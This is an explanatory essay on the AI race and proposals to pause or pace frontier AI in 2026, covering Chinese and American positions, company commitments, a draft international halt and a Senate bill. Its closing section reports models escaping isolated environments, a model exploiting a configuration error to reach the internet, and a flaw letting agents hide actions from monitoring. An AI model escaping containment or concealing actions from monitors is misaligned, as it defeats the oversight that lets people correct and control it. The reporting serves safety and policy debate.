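China's government talks more about using AI than about reaching superintelligence. In August 2025 its cabinet published an "AI Plus" plan for spreading AI through industry, health care and public services. But Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that AGI is his goal, and in September 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, described a path to superintelligence. A year later, as American executives called for a slower pace, ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* described the Chinese developers Zhipu and Moonshot as "turning the crank".

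In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a March 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that China has a stronger incentive than America to accept a mutual pause because China is behind. He adds that Xi Jinping has expressed some concern about AI's risks. But a country that is behind might also suspect that a pause would keep it behind.

After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. Both governments were willing to talk about the danger, but by November neither had agreed to slow AI through regulation. Two years earlier, they had reached a narrower agreement that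 AI should not make decisions about nuclear weapons.

This record doesn't show whether Beijing would hold back if Washington did. In the payoff example, if we are certain that the rival will race, racing is better for us at any risk short of 100%. An official who assumes that China will never stop would therefore choose to race without considering how large the danger is.

People in China can make the same argument just as well. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has some sympathy for Chinese laboratories that release their models openly. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he points out that countries outside Europe learned in the nineteenth century what happens to people who haven't industrialised when their opponents have. A Chinese official who remembers that history could conclude, as sincerely as Amodei, that his country mustn't let its rival build artificial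 general intelligence first.

### Whether it matters who is first

The technologist and author Ramez Naam thinks that frontier AI has no natural monopoly. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) argues that the greatest danger is concentrated power, and that many competing systems, used to check one another, would be safer than a single winner. If he is right, coming second may be less bad. Suppose the company that holds back while its rival races gets 40(1 − *p*) instead of 10(1 − *p*). At a risk of 50%, it then needs to be only one-third sure that its rival will hold back before doing so itself, instead of two-thirds sure.

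Naam says he would reconsider if he believed that a single AI model could pose a material extinction risk. Even then, being first would help only if a careful builder could control a system that a careless one couldn't. If Yudkowsky is right that nobody can control a superintelligence built with current methods, everyone dies no matter who builds it first. The race argument therefore holds only if AI is powerful enough that losing the race would be a disaster and the winner could control what it built.

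### Whether the careful companies have stayed careful

Anthropic's best evidence is its latest delay, in November 2026, when it postponed the initial training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January, to strengthen the model's safeguards. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had switched from improving the models' abilities to working on safety, security and related areas, and more than 100 other employees were following. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay, and that the company would extend it if security hadn't improved enough by January. Smaller research projects continued, so Anthropic will make up some of the lost time.

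Amodei also claims that Anthropic improves its rivals, calling this a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. TheZvi quotes this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and thinks the effect is real, but argues that Anthropic could have the same effect from second place, and that by staying at the front it also makes the others race faster towards superintelligence.

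On the other side, there is evidence that competition has changed Anthropic. In 2023 it promised to pause training if its safety measures couldn't keep up with its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped that promise. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

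The change follows from the race argument. If a company builds AGI to keep it out of careless hands, stopping while a careless rival is level with it defeats the purpose. But a promise to pause protects people most when the company has something to lose by pausing, and a company with a comfortable lead has little to lose. A company founded to be careful now uses the argument for its founding to justify being less careful when the race is close.

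Anthropic also circulated a draft federal law that would require the government to prove an imminent risk to a court in Washington, DC, before it could stop a company from training a model. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Rob Wiblin says that each order would expire after 45 days and that the government would then have to prove its case again. He doubts that a credible 10% chance of human extinction the following year would clearly be enough to get an order. A company confident of its own caution has less reason to fear a strong government power to stop training, although it might still fear that a hostile government would misuse it.

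Anthropic may well be more careful than its rivals, but the argument holds only if the difference is large enough to matter and lasts under the pressure of the race.

### Whether each newcomer speeds up the rest

The argument that someone else will build AGI has already led people to start several of the companies now racing to build it. Altman and Musk co-founded OpenAI as an alternative to Google. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they thought they could develop AI more safely, and Musk later founded xAI as an alternative to both Google and OpenAI. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's managers declared a "code red" and hurried out their own chatbot. These founders' efforts to make AGI safer do not seem to have reduced the number of companies racing to build it.

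Suppose a careless company working alone would run a 30% risk of catastrophe. A careful newcomer would run a 20% risk and have an even chance of finishing first. If its arrival doesn't hurry either company, the overall risk falls to 25%. But if competition makes both cut corners and raises each one's risk by ten points, the overall risk is 35%, higher than if the newcomer had stayed out. In this example, the newcomer reduces the overall risk only if competition adds less than five points to each company's risk.

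Nobody has measured that effect. The careful company might also bring benefits that the example leaves out, such as research that makes its rival's system safer. But the founders of a new company are poor judges of this, because they have a strong incentive to overrate their own care and little incentive to look for the harm they do by hurrying others.

### Stopping alone

In autumn 2026 Alexander argued against a position he named SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". His essay *Against SURA* defines it as the view that companies and countries worried about AI must stop building it even if they expect others to continue, and that worried employees must quit, whatever their job. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the definition in a long reply.

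Alexander's first choice is a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A. He thinks it probably won't happen, so he wants to protect a fallback, Plan C, in which the companies that take alignment seriously would get as far ahead as possible. They would pause just before AI became extremely dangerous, use their lead to make it safe, and release it at the last moment before the others caught up. If they stopped now, they would have no lead to use. Alexander puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 25%, but thinks a really good version of Plan C would have a better than 90% chance of working.

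Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called it "extremely wild" to expect a lead of six to twelve months to be enough to solve alignment. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China.

Others object to Plan C on principle. Buterin accuses Alexander of abandoning his own earlier ethics. Alexander used to praise "asymmetric weapons", such as honest argument, which work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. By contrast, anyone can race for power on the grounds that they are the good side, since nearly everyone thinks they are.

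Alexander answered that he wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender on the grounds that war is evil, or ask a country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. Ben Pace quotes this answer in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026) and suggests another comparison, in which drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government of Mexico and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to restore democracy later. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

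Nuclear disarmament is the best of Alexander's comparisons, because nuclear weapons also endanger people who never agreed to them. But unlike a missile, which stays in its silo unless somebody launches it, a misaligned superintelligence could kill people against its owner's wishes. Building one before an enemy does isn't much of a deterrent if it might attack both sides.

Mowshowitz also rejects the excuse that somebody else would do the evil thing anyway. But he accepts that a worldwide pause may never happen and that many of humanity's chances would then depend on a fallback, which he calls Alexander's strongest point. Unlike Alexander, he thinks that if a few more people or companies stopped, it would make a worldwide pause more likely and might even improve the fallback.

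Irving (2026) thinks Alexander attacked the weakest kind of unilateral pause. In the version Irving defends in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, a leading company announces that it has stopped capability research and moves the staff to alignment and products. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone else. If its rivals don't follow, it starts training again.

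Irving doubts that companies would find it easier to promise to pause if others do, because such a promise requires them to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals' actions, which companies seldom do. His own plan has some of the same difficulty, because the company would have to judge whether its rivals had stopped before deciding whether to resume. But its rivals would at least have a real pause to respond to. The heads of the laboratories haven't welcomed his plan. In an August interview published by Tom Reed, Irving said they "only want to do the non-unilateral things".

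Lifland proposes much the same policy for a country. The United States would pause first, partly to show China that it was serious, and then negotiate. It would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and only as fast as it needed to stay ahead.

Alexander, Mowshowitz and Irving's main empirical disagreement is about how much one company's halt would raise the chance that others stop. Suppose humanity has a 75% chance of survival if the careful company keeps racing, 65% if it stops for good and nobody follows, and 95% if the others stop too. A permanent halt is then worthwhile only if it has more than a one-in-three chance of making the others stop. If a pause that lapses lowers the chance of survival by only one percentage point when nobody follows, about a 5% chance of making them stop is enough. Someone could therefore share Alexander's doubts about permanent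 halts and still support Irving's kind of pause.

Anthropic's six-week delay is a weak test of this argument, because Amodei didn't make resuming depend on what his rivals did. Altman and Greg Brockman responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, which isn't the same as delaying a model. In a better test, a leading company would publicly stop all its frontier training and name the date it would resume if nobody joined it.

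### Quitting or staying

Individual researchers face a smaller version of the same choice. Mowshowitz thinks quitting a leading lab and raising the alarm obviously works. Jacob Coxon's resignation is the best example, since Amodei called for a slower pace four days later. A guest on ChinaTalk noted that even the singer Sheryl Crow was posting about Coxon.

But Coxon resigned less than two weeks after investigators published new details of the Hugging Face attack, and the public was already angry about data centres. His resignation may have drawn attention to a fear that was spreading anyway. A researcher who left in a quieter month might achieve much less.

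Employees who stay can also put pressure on their employers. Wiblin says companies fear losing staff who come to see them as the villains, and that many people inside them want to do the right thing. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, Alexander argues that a dozen top researchers could force a company to negotiate by threatening to walk out, because they are hard to replace. Unions at different companies could also agree to slow down together, since agreements between unions attract less antitrust scrutiny than agreements between companies.

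If top researchers are that hard to replace, "someone else would do my job" is a poor reason for one of them to keep making models more powerful. Her departure would slow her employer down, and she could still speak publicly afterwards. A safety researcher who is equally hard to replace has a better reason to stay, because the company may go on building AGI without her work to make it safer.

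## Whether a pause would work and what it would cost

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause. Its signatories wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the time to agree on safety rules, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused to pause. The laboratories did not pause, and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, founded an AI company that year.

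The companies later offered conditional promises instead, such as Anthropic's promise to pause, which it dropped in February 2026. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies said they wouldn't develop a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set. Each company would judge for itself whether it could keep the risks below those limits.

When supporters and critics debated a pause online in September 2023, they couldn't agree on what "pause" meant. People still use the word for at least four policies.

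### Kinds of halt

| | Who acts | What stops | What continues | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using up a lead | The leading company | Its own most advanced training or releases | Its safety work, its sales and everything its rivals do | Rivals catch up |
| National moratorium | One government | Advanced training in that country | Use of released models, and training abroad | New safety rules and a regulator to apply them |
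| International prohibition | The United States, China and as many others as possible | Advanced training and the research behind it, everywhere | Use of existing models, and narrow AI | Broad agreement that superintelligence would be safe |
| Pacing | Companies at first, then governments | Each new step, for a fixed time | Training, at a slower rate | Each wait runs out unless a regulator extends it |

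Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026. Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so, as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

How long a halt can last depends mainly on the participants' lead over the nearest competitor outside it. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei thinks the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Another country would probably catch up in a couple of years if China stopped too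 but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, so only a worldwide halt could last for decades.

If safety work cut a 50% risk by a tenth each year, the risk would fall to about 47% after six months, 40% after two years and 6% after twenty years. A short pause would help much more if it came when researchers had a nearly finished AGI to study, as Bostrom recommends.

### A draft agreement

In November 2025, Scher and his colleagues at MIRI published their draft plan for a worldwide halt. The United States and China would run the halt through a joint council, which could admit other powerful countries later.

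Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. This is a very low limit. GPT-4 took about twenty times as much computing in 2023, and Aguirre's proposed cap is a thousand times higher. But people could keep using existing models, and companies could still develop narrow AI such as self-driving cars.

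Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, so the agreement relies on finding the chips. Intelligence agencies and police would trace them through supply chains, electricity use and whistleblowers. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored building. There, inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

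The agreement would also restrict research, which Scher and colleagues dislike but consider necessary. Better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, too few to need monitoring. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to make such improvements, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

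Countries that broke the rules or refused to join would face export controls on chips and then sanctions. If those failed, the members could disrupt the work by other means, and Yudkowsky would include military strikes among them.

The halt could end once alignment researchers had several years of success, experts agreed that the researchers' methods would work on a superintelligence, and an internationally monitored project was ready to build one. That might take decades. Scher and his colleagues accept that the United States would lose its lead, inspections could expose secrets, and industry and investors would lose money. Some people would also die waiting for cures that more advanced AI might have found.

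The draft may already be partly out of date, because it is meant to take effect before AI can do much of the work of AI research. After that, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as the training of new ones. By November 2026, METR thought the use of AI probably explained most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. An agreement reached in 2027 might therefore have to restrict models that companies already have, which would cost more and require closer inspection.

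### Pacing the frontier

Supporters of pacing ask for much less than a pause. In July 2026, employees of AI companies described the competitive pressure on them in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" followed in September. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) lists the essay's three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

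In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the chance depends on how people build it. If he is right, the value of a delay depends on what developers do with the time.

Amodei's main proposal is a waiting period, which he compares to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. After training a model that advances the frontier, a company would have to wait before using it in research on more capable models. Safety research would be exempt. Anthropic now waits 14 days and may lengthen the wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

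At present a 14-day wait would hardly slow companies, because they take months to build each model and can keep using the previous one in the meantime. The wait would matter more if an AI could build its successor in a week. There could then be 52 generations of AI in a year without a wait, about 17 with a 14-day wait, and fewer than four with a 90-day wait.

Even 17 could be far too many. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that self-improvement might need only six more generations of Claude to reach the level he fears. Under Anthropic's own rule, six waits of 14 days would total just twelve weeks. He compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he ought to stop. This is a fair criticism of Anthropic's rule. It is less damaging to the law Amodei wants, under which six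 waits of 90 days would total about a year and a half.

Altman and Brockman suggested a different rule on the same day. Phillips (2026) reports in *Call Me A Radical* that they want companies to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before AI passes each new threshold of capability. Unlike a waiting period, which ends on a set date even if researchers have learned nothing, this rule could hold a company back for as long as its safeguards were inadequate. How strict it was would depend on who judged the safeguards.

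### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, half the number used to train GPT-4. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that wasn't already public. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

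Read literally, the rule against modifying these systems would stop companies from retraining a released model to fix a dangerous fault. Hendrycks, by contrast, wants companies to use a pause to make their models more secure.

The bill's definition of superintelligence is also very broad. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which most people would call AGI. If Hodak is right that today's models are already AGI, the bill might ban products now on sale, and the new department would have to supervise their destruction.

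Several employees of AI companies support the bill. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely result of the present course.

Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that both versions were still in committee after the midterms. Bills that haven't passed expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so supporters will have to reintroduce this one. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original backer of the bill, wants a pause and a ban at the top of their agenda. Sanders demanded both again in the Senate on 2 December and called AI a "national emergency". But Trump could veto the bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of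 each chamber. His administration has ruled out even mandatory licensing of new models.

### Overhang

An overhang is computing power or methods that accumulate during a pause and allow a sudden jump when it ends. Suppose the world's computing power doubles every year. If training stopped for three years while factories kept making chips, the first company to restart could immediately use eight times as much computing power. Researchers would miss the chance to study the models that would otherwise have been built in between.

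One reply to the overhang argument is that factories make so many chips because of AI progress. In *yams s shortform*, a series of forum comments, yams says this makes the argument almost indefensible, and adds that companies are building and restarting nuclear power plants to supply data centres. If nobody could use new chips to train better models, companies would buy fewer of them. They would still buy some to run existing models, so there would still be an overhang, but a smaller one.

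Governments could also end a pause gradually. If they doubled the limit on training each year, companies would take three years to reach the eightfold increase. But a pause might collapse because one country broke the agreement, and then nobody would control the pace.

Scher and his colleagues accept this danger so that people can go on using today's AI. If the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country that left the agreement might need ten years or more to rebuild. Their proposal would keep the chips, so a country that left could restart training much sooner.

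### Research in secret or abroad

A pause could also shift research to less careful developers, which is a serious objection to a national moratorium. If the United States stopped and China didn't, the next advances would probably come from Chinese laboratories within a year. Sanders and Casar would use export controls and seek international agreements, but their pause wouldn't depend on either.

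The objection that research would move elsewhere is weaker against a worldwide ban, which would leave it no legal place to go, though a government might still carry it on in secret. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 427*, Scott Alexander complains that debate has mostly failed to get past the false claim that a pause has to be unilateral.

An AGI project would be hard to hide as long as it needed thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Scher and his colleagues think large secret government facilities probably don't exist yet, but that governments may build them as they realize how much power superintelligence could bring. A ban would therefore be easier to enforce if it began soon.

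Openly released models are harder to control because nobody can recall the copies. On 1 December 2026, Jeff Bezos announced Ergo, an Amazon model with 1.1 trillion parameters that anyone may download and modify. At one byte per parameter, Ergo would just fit in the memory of 16 H100 chips, the most anyone could keep unmonitored under the draft agreement. A small group could therefore run Ergo in secret and perhaps retrain it a little, but it couldn't train a much more capable model from scratch with so few chips.

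### A surveillance state

Hendrycks said that he used to favour narrow technical rules, but that the companies had blocked them for years. According to Constantin, he concluded that the country now needed "a more blunt intervention". Hodak replied by warning that a ban on training would need a surveillance state.

At first, enforcement wouldn't require governments to watch ordinary people. A good gaming graphics card can do roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second, so it would need about 300 years to reach the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors could concentrate on data centres, much as nuclear inspectors concentrate on reactors and enrichment plants.

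But if training methods kept improving threefold each year, after five years the same card could produce an equally capable model in about sixteen months, provided the model fitted in its memory. Scher and his colleagues say that monitoring consumer computers would be wrong, and that it is unclear whether anyone could do it. They would instead restrict research that could improve training methods. Thousands of researchers would then have to accept interviews and investigation, and might lose the right to publish or even pursue some of their ideas. This would be a serious loss of freedom for them, though far short of exhaustive surveillance. Hodak's prediction could still come true if the restrictions failed and governments tried to maintain the ban anyway.

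Officials could also abuse their power over AI companies. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. The US government already used such a power in June 2026, when it banned Anthropic's model Claude Fable through export controls. In *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, Liron Shapira welcomes the ban as a precedent for pausing AI, though he thinks the government acted incompetently and from bad motives. His host, Prakash Narayanan, called the ban "a little bit of a small tyranny". Anthropic released a newer version of Fable in November, so the ban didn't last.

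Scher and his colleagues answer that the present course is more likely than a pause to lead to tyranny, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first aligned superintelligence. This reply is strong if one company gets far ahead, but weaker if several stay level, as Naam expects, because no small group would then have all the power. In either case, narrow powers, open decisions and review by several countries would make a pause harder to abuse.

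### A pause that never ends

Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that a temporary pause could become indefinite. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued that alignment research needs feedback from the newest models, so a pause would slow the research that was supposed to allow the pause to end. Bostrom has said it would be tragic if humanity never developed advanced AI.

Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers' estimates of extinction risk, thinks there is little danger that a pause would become permanent. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (KatjaGrace, 2026), posted on 10 November, she compares the worry to that of someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case he can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters say, she argues, people are unlikely to forget about it for ever. She also thinks too much regulation would do far less harm than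 too little.

The history of nuclear power suggests that a pause could last for decades without being permanent. American companies started almost no new reactors for about thirty years after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, although no federal law banned them. Some are now restarting closed plants because data centres need the electricity.

Grace is probably right that people would eventually return to AI, but a thirty-year pause would still be terrible for many people alive now. At the present death rate, nearly two billion people would die during the pause. If AGI could have saved them, that loss would equal the expected deaths from adding about 23 percentage points to the risk of extinction. If future generations count equally, a thirty-year delay matters very little compared with even a small reduction in that risk.

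The conditions for ending a pause affect how long it lasts. Under Sanders and Casar's bill, a president could prolong the pause by leaving the new department short of staff, or end it sooner by filling the department quickly and approving weak rules. Scher and his colleagues' conditions are harder to manipulate, but if Belrose is right about feedback, researchers might never meet them using only weak models. Governments could respond by allowing a few closely monitored experiments with stronger models.

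### Investment that never returns

*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, LessWrong, 30 November 2026) argues that a pause would waste humanity's best chance to build superintelligence. It attributes AI progress to growing investment and the falling price of computing. Because investment depends on momentum and market sentiment, a pause would probably scare investors away, leaving only cheaper computing to drive progress. The essay treats never building superintelligence as worse than a moderate risk of extinction, because without it everyone now alive would die anyway.

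But cheaper computing could eventually make up for the lost investment. If investment fell by 90% and never recovered, and the price of computing halved every two years, companies could afford as much computing as before after nearly seven years. If investment fell by 99%, it would take about thirteen years. Better training methods would shorten the wait, while a slower fall in prices would lengthen it. Nearly seven years of deaths at the present rate would come to over 400 million, about as many as the expected deaths from a five-percentage-point increase in extinction risk. That is a heavy loss for people alive now, but superintelligence could still be built after the delay.

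Investors may also leave without a pause. AI shares were falling sharply in November 2026. In *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage*, the investor David Cahn (2026) blames unsustainable spending on data centres and chips, and says AI itself was improving faster than ever. His account supports the essay's claim that investment is fragile but weakens its case against a pause, because a pause would drive away less investment if the boom is going to end anyway.

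A critic of pauses also can't rely fully on both this argument and the overhang argument, because the more investment a pause drives away, the fewer chips will accumulate during it.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its isolated environment. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the pause lasted two weeks, though the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped using some riskier training environments for several weeks that summer, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

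OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time it stopped both training its most capable models and using them internally. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that agents moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, tightened its networks and resumed training on 1 October.

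So even eleven days were enough to find and fix serious faults. One was in Brotli, a data-compression program that many websites use, so the fix also helped people outside OpenAI. But outsiders couldn't confirm that OpenAI's systems were now safe. In October METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, described weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

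These repairs were mostly about containing AI agents. They made it harder for a model with bad goals to escape, but didn't show how to give a model good goals. Eleven days is probably enough time to repair a network, but solving alignment would probably take far longer.

Anthropic's delay to its next flagship model is longer, at least six weeks, and was still going on in early December. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check when training begins. Anthropic had also already told investors about the delay, which it put at more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. Tech Trenches still believes that the company changed its schedule in some way, since a false statement in a prospectus could lead to legal trouble.

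No rival is known to have stopped in response to any of these pauses. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's second pause began. A Google manager said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic released two new models in November, shortly before it announced its delay. It is now holding back general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

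The pauses don't seem to have cost the companies much either. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day. A pause of several years would be much more expensive and would give the companies a much stronger reason to end it early. In 2026 each company decided for itself when it was safe to resume.
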